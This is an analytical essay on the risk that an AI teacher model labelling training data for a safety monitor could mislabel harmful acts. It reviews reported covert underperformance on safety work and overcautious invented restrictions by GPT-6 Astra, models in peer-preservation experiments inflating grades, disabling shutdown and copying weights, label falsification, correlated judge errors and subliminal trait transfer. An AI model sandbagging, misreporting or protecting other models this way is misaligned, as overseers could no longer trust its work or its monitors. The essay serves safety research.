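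The lack of sabotage would be more reassuring if the models had been unable to recognise the tests. They mostly couldn't tell simulated sessions from real ones on ordinary coding tasks, where the best model was right 62% of the time and guessing would give 50%. They did far better on the sabotage scenarios and often cited the high stakes as evidence of a test. The early Opus 4.5 mentioned without prompting that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases when it answered without reasoning first and 17.1% when it reasoned. The figures for Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it was confident of not being caught, and that their tests could have missed this.

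Labelling may be easier to test than research assistance. It is repetitive work with few signs of high stakes, and a developer can mix cases with known answers into a real job. A teacher trying to behave well only in tests would have few clues about which cases were tests.

A more basic limit of this study is that its models may not be misaligned in the relevant way, in which case they would have no reason to sabotage anything, however easy it was. The circularity argument depends on how likely a teacher is to mislabel *if it is misaligned*. The result is a reason to lower $P(M)$, the probability in the earlier formula that the model is misaligned, but it is much weaker evidence about what a misaligned model would do with the same opportunities.

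### GPT-6 Astra's weaker work on safety tasks

A later model, GPT-6 Astra, did covertly underperform. In August 2026, OpenAI researchers who used it for safety work began to complain about it. It added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself. A project on evaluating sabotage by AI models made no progress for days, then moved quickly once the researcher switched to another model. OpenAI published its investigation on 4 November. *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives a detailed account.

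To test whether the subject of the work made the difference, OpenAI built pairs of coding tasks with technically identical code. Only the variable and function names, comments and documentation differed, making one version look like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. OpenAI scored the work against a rubric that Astra could not see. Astra completed about 10% of the rubric items in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did about equally well on both.

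Open refusals explain little of this gap of six percentage points. The gap was still 5 points after OpenAI excluded refusals, and 4.7 after it also excluded runs in which Astra's written reasoning contained an explicit decision to withhold help. It fell to 0.75 points only when OpenAI removed every run whose reasoning expressed even a brief ethical doubt. That suggests a link between the doubts and the poor work, but it doesn't prove that the doubts caused the poor work. The safety wording may have produced both, and removing the runs with doubts also removes the tasks on which the two versions seemed most different to the model.

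The simplest explanation OpenAI offers is over-caution. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and much safety research resembles such requests because it involves writing attacks or training a model to evade monitors. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes OpenAI's Marcus Williams as suggesting that Astra finds these tasks "sketchy" but doesn't want to refuse them openly. The gap grew by half when the developer instructed the model to be careful. That fits over-caution well, and better than it fits a plan to undermine safety research, which wouldn't obviously depend on a reminder to be careful.

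The training record also suggests that the underperformance was a habit. The gap was close to zero at the start of Astra's reinforcement learning and widened to six points during it. OpenAI found that one of the graders used to score the model's attempts in this training rated covert underperformance higher, in some tests, than either openly refusing or doing the full work. Training against such a grader could make every copy of a model underperform covertly without any copy having a long-term aim. OpenAI has not established that the grader was the cause. It also suspected a dataset from an earlier stage of training, which made the model more likely to invent restrictions on what it was allowed to do. Subtracting the dataset's effect from Astra's parameters closed the gap, but further experiments did not show that the dataset alone could explain the behaviour.

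OpenAI searched many of Astra's reasoning records and found no evidence that it was hiding its abilities, trying to influence decisions about its deployment, or strategically obstructing safety research. This is weaker evidence than it would have been for an earlier model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to underperform without being detected, it succeeded. However, Astra did sometimes write down a decision to withhold help, citing safety. A model hiding a plot would more likely have left out that decision too.

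The motive matters less to a developer who has to rely on the work. The researcher Neel Nanda, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, argues that an aligned model would tell the user that it didn't want to help. In OpenAI's internal use, Astra explicitly decided to withhold help without telling the user in 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests. The true rates could be higher, because most of the gap in the coding test came from runs in which Astra didn't state such a decision.

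Several of the incidents came close to tampering with training data. When asked to export data that included a grading model's reasoning, Astra left the reasoning out and decided not to mention this in its summary. It also filtered some samples out of a safety evaluation without making this clear. The Russian business outlet Инк reports that Astra excluded a source describing violence from another evaluation. A teacher with this habit might drop the most disturbing transcripts from a monitor's training set without saying so, and those could be the ones the monitor most needs.

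An over-cautious teacher seems more likely to label innocent acts as harmful than to excuse harmful ones, which would give the monitor more false alarms rather than a blind spot. The closest thing to evidence of subtle errors in Astra's work is an anecdote that Mowshowitz relays from an employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against the development of superhuman AI. The employee said that Astra seemed to put small mistakes into work for the institute but not into work for a youth arts charity. This is one person's impression of two quite different kinds of task, with no matched pairs like OpenAI's.

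The way researchers discovered the problem is more worrying for anyone who relies on a teacher. OpenAI's misalignment monitors did not flag most of the early sessions as misaligned, and researchers noticed the problem because their projects stalled. A labelling job would not stall if the labels got worse, because the teacher would still return a verdict for every case.

### Scores inflated to protect another model

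Astra's shortfall had no obvious beneficiary, but in the experiments in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026), another model stood to benefit. The researchers gave a model a task that would lead to the other model's shutdown if done properly. Nobody told it to protect the other model, which the researchers call its peer. It learned about its past cooperation with the peer from a company file, its instructions or a stored memory. All eight models in the study, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes acted to protect the peer.

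Two of the scenarios resemble labelling, and *Peer-Preservation in LLMs* (2026), a partial replication, describes both. In one, the model reads a year of financial data about the peer's performance and has to grade the peer from A to C. The data show steady losses, so the company's guidelines require a C, which means shutdown. In the other, the model marks 20 of the peer's answers against a benchmark. The company will retire the peer if it scores below a threshold, and its answers are too poor to pass. A variant of this second scenario compares the marks a model gives when it believes people are watching with those it gives when it believes they aren't.

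Some models raised the scores. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that Gemini 3 Pro invented elaborate technical reasons for marking wrong answers as right, and wrote in its private notes that it did so to lift its peer above the threshold. This is very close to what a dishonest teacher would do, including the misleading rationale. A student trained on those marks would learn the false verdicts and a plausible way to argue for them.

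The study's most striking rates are for behaviours other than falsifying scores. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had worked well with the peer, and Gemini 3 Pro copied the peer's weights (its parameters) to another server in up to 97%. The replication gives only a rough idea of how often one small open model, OLMo-3-7B, inflates scores. After all its training, its rates for the four kinds of misbehaviour added up to 15.1%. Marking honestly only when observed made up 5.0 points of this and copying weights 2.8, which leaves about 7 points for disabling shutdown and inflating scores combined. A 7-billion-parameter model is a poor guide to the models a developer would choose as a teacher, but its results show how much the rate can depend on the type of misbehaviour.

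The high figures still show that Gemini 3 Flash was consistent. It made the same choice in almost every one of many separate runs, and no run could influence another. Copies can therefore follow a common policy without communicating, at least when each faces an identical situation. Transcripts in a real labelling job vary widely, so the copies would also have to recognise which ones the policy covered. Such policies may also change over time. When Potter and colleagues later repeated their tests on Gemini 3 Flash with the same setup, the results differed from those they had published.

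The replication suggests that the behaviour is broader than loyalty among AI systems. When its researchers replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad review, the four models they tested protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI. Across five sizes of the open model Qwen3.5, the larger versions also tended to misbehave less, though not at every step. If the behaviour came from strategic planning, we might expect more of it from the more capable versions. Potter and colleagues list four possible explanations: role-play, patterns in the training data, an overly broad idea of harm and a real drive towards preservation. Kahn quotes Dawn Song, who led the study, as saying that the team does not know which is right.

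In these scenarios, the model is also given most of what a dishonest teacher would otherwise have to work out. It knows what its marks are for, who will suffer from a low one, and how high the score has to be. All 20 marks come from one session, so separate copies don't need to coordinate. A labelling prompt normally contains none of this information. Developers can keep it that way by leaving out the consequences of a label, including which model produced the transcript and what will happen to that model. A very capable teacher might still infer this information.

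### Falsified labels

The published result closest to a direct test comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming. According to *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Apollo had the models carry out a mock research project, and Astra's rate of label falsification was 0.17%, about half of Sol's 0.36%.

At Astra's rate, a training set of 97,000 labels, like Llama Guard's, would contain about 165 false ones. They would do little harm if they were scattered at random. But if the set contained only 150 examples of a particular kind of sabotage, 165 false labels would be enough to mark all of them harmless. So the average rate matters less than where the errors fall. Motive also matters, because an agent may make up labels to finish a tedious job or to get a tidier result, and there is no reason to expect such errors to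 favour a future schemer.

Researchers could learn more by testing a model they know is misaligned. They could train a model to have a hidden aim, have it label transcripts whose true labels they already know, and compare its errors with those of an unaltered copy. If the altered model made more errors only on acts that served its aim, that would be good evidence of deliberate mislabelling. Running the test with and without telling the model what the labels are for would show how much it could work out unaided. Anthropic has already built deliberately misaligned models to test its monitors, and similar models could serve as teachers.

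The result would still need careful interpretation, because an aim that researchers train into a model may not work like one that arises by accident. Anthropic similarly argues that simulated misbehaviour matters only to the extent that a comparable situation could arise in real use and the model would behave the same way there.

Even a rough answer would be useful. If a misaligned teacher had a one in ten chance of mislabelling the crucial cases, the monitor's silence in the earlier example would lower the probability of misalignment from 10% to about 2.6%, rather than to 4%. If mislabelling were certain, silence would lower it only to 6%.

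## Shared mistakes and favouritism between related models

A teacher doesn't have to plan anything to leave a blind spot in a monitor. If it learned to judge acts in much the same way as the agent did, it will tend to excuse the acts that the agent wrongly took to be acceptable. This is a case of correlated error. Two judges have correlated errors when each is more likely to be wrong on a case that the other also gets wrong. (A judge is any model that scores or labels another model's output.)

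Suppose two judges each label 1,000 transcripts and get 950 right. If their errors are independent, the second judge correctly labels about 95% of the 50 transcripts that the first gets wrong, and mislabels only two or three of them. If the judges instead share 40 of their 50 errors, each is still 95% accurate, but the second mislabels 40 of the transcripts that the first gets wrong, about 16 times as many.

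The overlap matters even more when the first judge is the agent itself. An agent that isn't scheming will mostly avoid acts it recognises as harmful, so many of the harmful acts it does commit are ones it misjudged. Such an agent might turn down 950 of 1,000 chances to do harm and take the other 50, judging them harmless. A monitor that catches 95% of all 1,000 cases would flag 47 or 48 of those 50 acts if its errors were independent of the agent's, but only ten, or 20%, if it shared 40 of the agent's misjudgements. This is a worst case, because agents also do things they can identify as wrong when asked, and a monitor with the same judgement could still catch those.

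### Measuring the overlap in mistakes

Raw agreement is a poor measure of shared error, because two accurate judges agree most of the time simply by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a measure that corrects for this, called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement):

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}} .$$

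The observed agreement, $c_{\text{obs}}$, is the probability that two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities, averaged over all questions:

$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{o} p_1(o)\,p_2(o) .$$

Here $D$ is the set of questions and $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ are the probabilities that the two models give to option $o$. The expected agreement, $c_{\text{exp}}$, is what independent models of the same accuracy would reach. If $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and question $x$ has $n_x$ options, then

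$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + (1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\,\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\frac{1}{n_x - 1} .$$

A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 is the maximum. In the example with two labels and two 95%-accurate judges, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.905. The independent judges agree on 90.5% of transcripts, so their CAPA is 0. The judges with mostly shared mistakes agree on 98%, so their CAPA is about 0.79. The rise of 7.5 percentage points in agreement comes nearly all from shared mistakes, though it might look like an improvement in quality.

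Goel and colleagues then tested whether judges give higher marks to models that resemble them. They had 39 models answer 8,707 hard questions, once as multiple choice and once in free text. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure how similar each model was to each of nine judges. The judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple choice (51% against 41%). Across all nine judges, the correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84. Part of this correlation reflected accuracy, since the models most similar to a good judge are often good themselves. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained statistically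 significant for every judge.

A model can overrate similar models because it shares their mistakes, even if it has no preference for them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used one model's answers as the answer key for judging others, and found that this overrated models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same company. If the judge's own answer is wrong, it will mark the same wrong answer as correct when another model gives it. Likewise, a teacher that treats weakening a safety check as acceptable will label that act harmless, whichever agent did it.

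### Whether more capable models share more mistakes

Goel and colleagues found that more capable models had more mistakes in common, which is bad news because developers usually want a capable teacher. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the group, the higher its CAPA. Harder questions explained little of the trend, but they couldn't establish what caused it.

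Kim and colleagues reached the same conclusion at about the same time. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate pairs agreed more often when both were wrong, even after the researchers controlled for whether the models shared a developer.

The trend also appears in a test of much newer models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked judges which of two responses was better and compared their choices with reference labels. Five small open-weight judges were 66% accurate on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.20. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were 91–93% accurate, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent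 judges would have. The trend was less clear on a second dataset, about safety. The same three models had an error correlation of 0.60 but were only slightly more accurate than the small ones, and the errors of three Gemini models were hardly more correlated than those of the small ones.

Other evidence is mixed. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) reports that agreement between models rises with size and recency, but most of its newest models are also closed and many are among the strongest, so it can't separate these causes. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), by contrast, Claude and Gemini stayed closest to the intended answers across 62 tasks, yet their error patterns were almost uncorrelated (0.12). A cluster of other models had an average correlation of 0.90. The trend is fairly well supported on average, but a particular pair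 of strong models can be an exception.

The evidence that related models share more mistakes than unrelated ones is mixed. In Kim and colleagues' data, sharing a developer raised agreement on errors by 6.6 percentage points on one leaderboard and 2.2 on the other. Hossain and colleagues found more shared error within model families on one dataset and less on another. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which tested rough numerical estimates, found no clear difference between related and unrelated pairs, though errors were strongly correlated in both. An error in the answer key would also look like a shared mistake, but removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed the shared error very little.

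Coming from another developer does not by itself make a teacher model independent. How differently two models write may be a better guide. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) estimated this difference for 38 models from how much space a compression program saved by compressing their answers together. On ten separate benchmarks, chance-corrected agreement on wrong answers was 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the most different, which is about half as much but still above chance.

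Nearly all these tests use questions about knowledge, reasoning or the quality of a response. Any claim that models share as many mistakes when judging sabotage by an agent is therefore an inference from these tests.

### Preference leakage

A judge may also favour a model trained on text the judge wrote. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained two copies of a small model, one on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Gemini then each judged which copy responded better to new questions. If the judges were neutral, each copy's win rate would be about the same under both.

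The preference leakage score measures the departure from this. Write $W_{ij}$ for the share of comparisons that student $i$ wins when model $j$ is the judge, and $A_i$ for the average of $W_{ii}$ and $W_{ij}$. The score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-A_i}{A_i}+\frac{W_{jj}-A_j}{A_j}\right) .$$

If the two students are equally good on average, the score is the difference between a student's win rate under its own teacher and its win rate under the other judge. For example, a score of 23.6% would mean that a student wins about 62% of comparisons when its teacher judges and 38% when the other model does.

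Li and colleagues varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data:

| Relation between the judge and the writer of the training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer was itself trained on the judge's text | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series | 2.8% |

The judges and students in the last row are still related, because GPT-3.5 judged a student of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.0 judged a student of Gemini 1.5. The second row is the most relevant to the circularity argument because it shows that the favouritism can persist through an extra generation of training. A developer creates a similar arrangement by training a new agent partly on an older model's text and then using the older model to label the agent's transcripts.

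The effect was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. The score also can't show which judge is right, since two companies could train their models to different but reasonable standards. Li and colleagues therefore ran a separate test against human choices, in which GPT-4's mistakes did favour its own students. The judges did about as well as chance at recognising their students' answers, so they were probably responding to familiar features rather than knowingly protecting a related model, as models did in the peer-preservation experiments. When the researchers had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, the GPT–Gemini score fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

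A more careful comparison suggests that models do favour their own families, but modestly. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 judgements from four families of open models and compared how different judges treated the same answers. Every family received more support from its own judge than from the others, by 6.7 percentage points on average, and Qwen and Yi were equally biased. A simpler comparison, of how each judge treated its relatives and other models, made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi unbiased, mainly because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. About three-fifths of the statistical effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for how predictable each judge found the text. An earlier study, *Play Favorites* (2025), found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own output but that Llama and Mistral judges did not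 favour their families.

### Judging an action just taken

A third bias depends on how the developer asks for the judgement. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate code and computer actions for correctness or risk. In the neutral version, they presented the action in a fresh conversation as something the user had supplied. In the other versions, the model rated the action either in the same response that produced it or in answer to a follow-up question.

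The models tended to rate the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared to be their own. In a coding test where automated checks showed which solutions worked, neutral ratings separated good code from bad with a standard AUROC of 0.99, where guessing scores 0.5. The AUROC fell to 0.89 when the model rated its code in the same response that produced it, because the ratings of faulty code rose most. In another test, models were five times as likely to approve code with a security flaw planted by a hidden instruction when the code appeared to be their own. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but 0 after it had sent them.

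The bias came mainly from where the action appeared in the conversation, and it was strongest when the model really had produced the action. Telling a model in a fresh conversation that it had written the code made little difference. A developer who tests a monitor on a fixed set of other models' actions could easily miss the bias. In the coding test, the monitor's AUROC on such actions stayed at 0.99 even when the conversation presented them as its own.

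Khullar and colleagues call this a "collusion-like" failure in models that aren't scheming. It is also the easiest of these biases to avoid, because a teacher that reads finished transcripts in a fresh conversation should mostly not show it. The main risk is in a cheaper pipeline where each agent grades its own work at the end of a task and the grades are saved as training labels.

### What a student could inherit

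These experiments measured the judges, not monitors trained on their verdicts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says a student judge inherits its teacher's biases, including the teacher's preference for its own output, but gives no experiment to support this. The inference is reasonable for some biases and weaker for others.

Shared mistakes are the most likely to pass from teacher to student, because they are consistent and so easy to learn. Favouritism based on style could pass on too, because the style is visible in the transcript. Li and colleagues trained a small classifier to tell which of three teachers a student had learned from, and it was right 82.4% of the time. A small monitor could therefore learn to treat transcripts in a certain style as harmless if the teacher usually labelled them that way. Favouritism based on predictability is harder to copy, because text that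 is predictable to the teacher may not be predictable to a student built on a different base model. The student would have to learn the bias through some visible feature.

If the teacher has self-attribution bias, the student would probably learn to give faulty code or leaked documents a low risk score, rather than to favour its own actions. This leniency would then apply to every agent the student monitors.

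The closest direct evidence comes from *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), which used a judge's verdicts as the reward in reinforcement learning. The student models learned to refuse new questions of the kind on which the judge rejected answers. They refused these questions more than students trained on a scrambled copy of the same verdicts, so the pattern of verdicts mattered as well as their number. The difference was large for a Llama student but could have been zero for a Qwen student. The study trained students to answer questions and did not test them as judges of other models.

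General work on distillation adds some support. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that students pick up their teachers' wrong behaviour disproportionately, and more so as training relies more on the teacher. A monitor trained only on a teacher's labels relies on it completely. But the paper studied general neural networks, and its result is not evidence about favouritism specifically.

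### Averaging over several judges

Taking a vote among several models works well when their errors are unrelated, but less well when they share mistakes. In the example of two 95%-accurate judges, suppose the developer keeps only the transcripts on which they agree. If their errors are independent, the share of wrong labels falls from 5% to about 0.3%. If they share 40 of their 50 mistakes, it falls only to 4.1%, because the filter can't remove the mistakes they have in common.

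The size of the loss follows from a standard formula. If $k$ judges have equally variable errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their average error is $1+(k-1)\rho$ times what it would be with independent judges. They are therefore worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. As $k$ grows, this approaches $1/\rho$, so with a correlation of 0.4 no number of judges is worth more than 2.5.

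Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models had to say whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. With an average correlation of 0.39, the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. The panel was 72.0% accurate, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% for a simulated panel of independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent. Keeping only one model per family didn't help, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated.

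Asking one teacher the same question repeatedly is even worse. In the study of numerical estimates, errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for two different models. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested juries made up of one model and found that a forecast assuming independent errors missed their accuracy by 8 to 9 percentage points, while one that allowed for correlation missed it by less than one.

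Diversity helps when the judges make different mistakes. Strong and weak judges shared few mistakes in the tests by Hossain and colleagues, so adding five small models to six strong ones doubled the panel's effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8. This raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%, but GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3% on their own. On the safety dataset, the mixed panel was the most accurate, at 71.3%.

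Judges can share a blind spot even when the average correlation between their errors is low. Suppose three judges each miss 10 of 100 acts of sabotage, and any two of them have 4 misses in common. All three might miss the same 4 acts, or each pair might share a different 4, so that at least one judge catches every act. The correlations are identical, but a developer who investigates whatever any judge flags would miss 4 acts in the first case and none in the second.

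Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves the general point and shows that it matters in practice. All 67 models in the study failed on the same 17 mathematics problems. These made up 5.2% of the set, more than twice the 2.3% expected from the models' pairwise correlations. The estimate is rough because 17 is a small number, but no method of voting or choosing among the models' answers could have got those problems right.

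Weighting the votes can recover some of the loss. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, gave less weight to judges that tended to fail on the same questions as other judges or the model under review. This improved accuracy by 3.5 percentage points over a simple majority. The methods Kohli tested did less well, and the stable ones closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Kuai and colleagues also needed questions with known answers to find the shared failures. A developer checking for quiet sabotage may have only the teachers' verdicts, and the teachers will agree just as often if they share a blind spot as if they are all correct.

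## Do a teacher's hidden faults pass into the student?

A teacher's blind spot harms a monitor only if training copies it into the student. In the simple case, the teacher labels a class of harmful acts as harmless and the student learns to do the same. In what researchers call subliminal learning, the student picks up a trait of the teacher from data that show no visible sign of it. Every label could then be correct, and a person who read the whole training set would find nothing wrong.

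### Learning a blind spot from wrong labels

A student copies its teacher's consistent errors even if the two models are unrelated and the teacher has no hidden aim. It would learn the same errors from human labellers who made them.

Correct labels can counteract the teacher's if they have enough weight in training. Take a harmful act that the teacher thinks has only a probability $q$ of being harmful. Under the mixed loss that Lu and Liu use, where $\alpha$ is the weight on the teacher, the student's loss is lowest when its own probability is

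$$p = (1-\alpha) + \alpha q .$$

If $q$ is 5% and the two weights are equal, the student's score is 52.5%, so a monitor with a threshold of 50% narrowly flags the act. With 90% of the weight on the teacher, the score is 14.5% and the monitor misses the act. The formula assumes that the developer has correct labels for these acts, but there may be none for a real blind spot, because nobody knows where it is.

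A small student may fail to copy a teacher's narrow blind spot because it can't recognise the cases the blind spot covers. Suppose a teacher correctly labels 2,000 transcripts of agents tampering with tests as harmful, but marks another 150 as harmless because the tests were safety tests. A student that can't tell the two kinds apart will give both a 93% probability of being harmful (2,000/2,150), and will flag the cases its teacher missed. A broad blind spot is less likely to be corrected this way, because fewer similar cases are labelled correctly. The student could also extend the mistake, for example by treating a disabled audit log as harmless after learning to treat a disabled safety test that way. These points are inferred from how the loss works rather than from experiments with trained monitors.

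The earlier calculation gave a 50% chance that the student would absorb a misaligned teacher's errors without anyone noticing. If the errors are broad and consistent, the student will almost certainly absorb them, so most of the uncertainty is about whether anyone would notice.

### A preference hidden in numbers

Subliminal learning would be harder to notice, because there may be no wrong labels to find. Cloud, Le and colleagues first demonstrated it in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), which *Nature* published in 2026. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers told a teacher model that it loved cats and thought about them all the time, then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tuned a student on the remaining lists.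 The student, a copy of the same model, never saw the instruction about cats, but it often said cats when asked for its favourite animal.

The effect was strong and consistent in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. In the open model Qwen2.5-7B, Cloud and colleagues found it for only four animals. Misaligned behaviour, and not just a harmless fondness for cats, passed from teacher to student in the same study, as Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) point out in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*. Cloud and colleagues did not find the effect between models that started from different weights.

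They also produced it in a much smaller network, where it is easier to see what is happening. A network that classifies handwritten digits normally has ten outputs, one per digit. The researchers added extra outputs that stood for nothing and trained the teacher on the digit outputs only. The extra outputs changed anyway, because all the outputs share the same inner layers. A student with the same initial weights then learned to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise, without seeing any digits or labels. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that three extra outputs were enough for the student to classify over half of a set of real digits correctly, where guessing would get 10%.

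### The theorem and its limits

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this result. It assumes that the teacher and the student start from identical weights and that the teacher has taken one small training step, $\Delta_T$, away from those weights. The student then takes one small step to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's. The inputs can be anything, including noise.

Let $J$ be the matrix that describes how the outputs on those inputs change when the weights change slightly. Before the student moves, the two models' outputs differ by about $J\Delta_T$. The gradient step that reduces the squared difference is

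$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \Delta_T ,$$

where $\eta$ is a small positive number, the learning rate. The overlap between the student's step and the teacher's is then

$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0 .$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves in a direction opposed to the teacher's. If the teacher's step followed the gradient of its loss on some task, and both steps are small enough, the student's step can't increase that loss, even though the student was never trained on the task.

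For example, suppose a model has just two weights, $a$ and $b$. Its visible output is $a+b$, and a hidden habit depends only on $b$. Training raises the teacher's $b$ by 1, so the visible output also rises by 1. A student that learns to match that output by gradient descent will raise both weights by 0.5, so it picks up half of the teacher's hidden change. If the visible output had depended only on $a$, it would have stayed the same and the student would have learned nothing.

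The theorem applies to the teacher's change as a whole and to the task that the teacher trained on, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular side effect of that training will pass to the student, and misalignment could well be a side effect. In the same model, suppose training instead raises the teacher's $a$ by 2 and lowers its $b$ by 1. The visible output again rises by 1, and the student again raises both weights by 0.5. The overlap is still positive ($2 \times 0.5 - 1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$), but the student's hidden habit has moved in the opposite direction to the teacher's.

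Real training also takes many steps, not one. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that part of the pull towards the teacher persists over many steps, but the strict guarantee is lost as the weights drift and other examples interfere. In the small networks studied in *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026), the student's performance rose at first as the teacher moved away from the shared starting point, then fell when the teacher had moved too far. The theorem also doesn't cover models with different starting weights, so it doesn't prove that they are safe from subliminal learning.

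### Whether the models have to be related

If subliminal learning happened only between related models, a developer could avoid the problem by choosing an unrelated teacher. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this on small language models with a public training history, mainly the 160-million-parameter Pythia. They varied the model's initial random weights, the order of its training text, the text itself, its size and its architecture. A published set of Pythia models that were supposed to have different initial weights turned out to share them, so the researchers had to train two new models.

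Each teacher learned to prefer an animal and then wrote lists of numbers, on which a student trained. Tang and colleagues compared the student's probability of naming that animal with the probabilities of control students, which had trained on numbers from an unaltered model. They found statistically significant transfer in every condition, but it was much weaker when the models differed:

| Teacher and student | Share of runs in which the student beat every control | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
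|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different text order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same text order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and text order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo, a different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

The last column leaves out runs in which the student did not beat the controls, so it overstates the typical effect, especially in the lower rows. The gap was smaller among OLMo models with about a billion parameters, where the median rise was 9.6 points when the teacher and student were the same model and 2.5 points when they differed in both initial weights and training text.

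These results are compatible with the theorem, which assumes that the teacher and student share a starting point. That is the point at which they begin to differ, which for a language model is usually the finished base model, just before fine-tuning. Only the same-model pairs meet that condition, and they show by far the largest effect in both families. Two models that had the same random weights but were trained on their text in a different order already differ by the time fine-tuning begins. So the study shows that some transfer can occur without a shared starting point, but it also suggests that sharing one makes transfer much stronger.

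Transfer between different models may occur because part of the signal is very simple. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often the teacher had used each number. This preserved 40–92% of the transfer in same-model Pythia pairs, and a different model might well pick up such a simple pattern. In OLMo, only 5–36% of the transfer survived, and Cloud and colleagues found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect in GPT-4.1 nano. The signal in those models seems to depend more on the order of the numbers, which could be more specific to a single model.

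Tang and colleagues also tried a method in which the student writes ordinary text and learns from the teacher's probabilities for each next word. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But the training signal included the teacher's probability for the word "bear", so the preference was not fully hidden. In a version that used only the teacher's most likely words, the researchers removed animal names from the signal, and almost nothing then passed from the 160-million-parameter Pythia to the 410-million-parameter one.

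Ordinary text may carry hidden traits better than numbers do. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that planted preferences can pass through ordinary text from one model family to another, and can survive filtering and paraphrasing of the data.

### Whether the effect is an artifact of cheap fine-tuning

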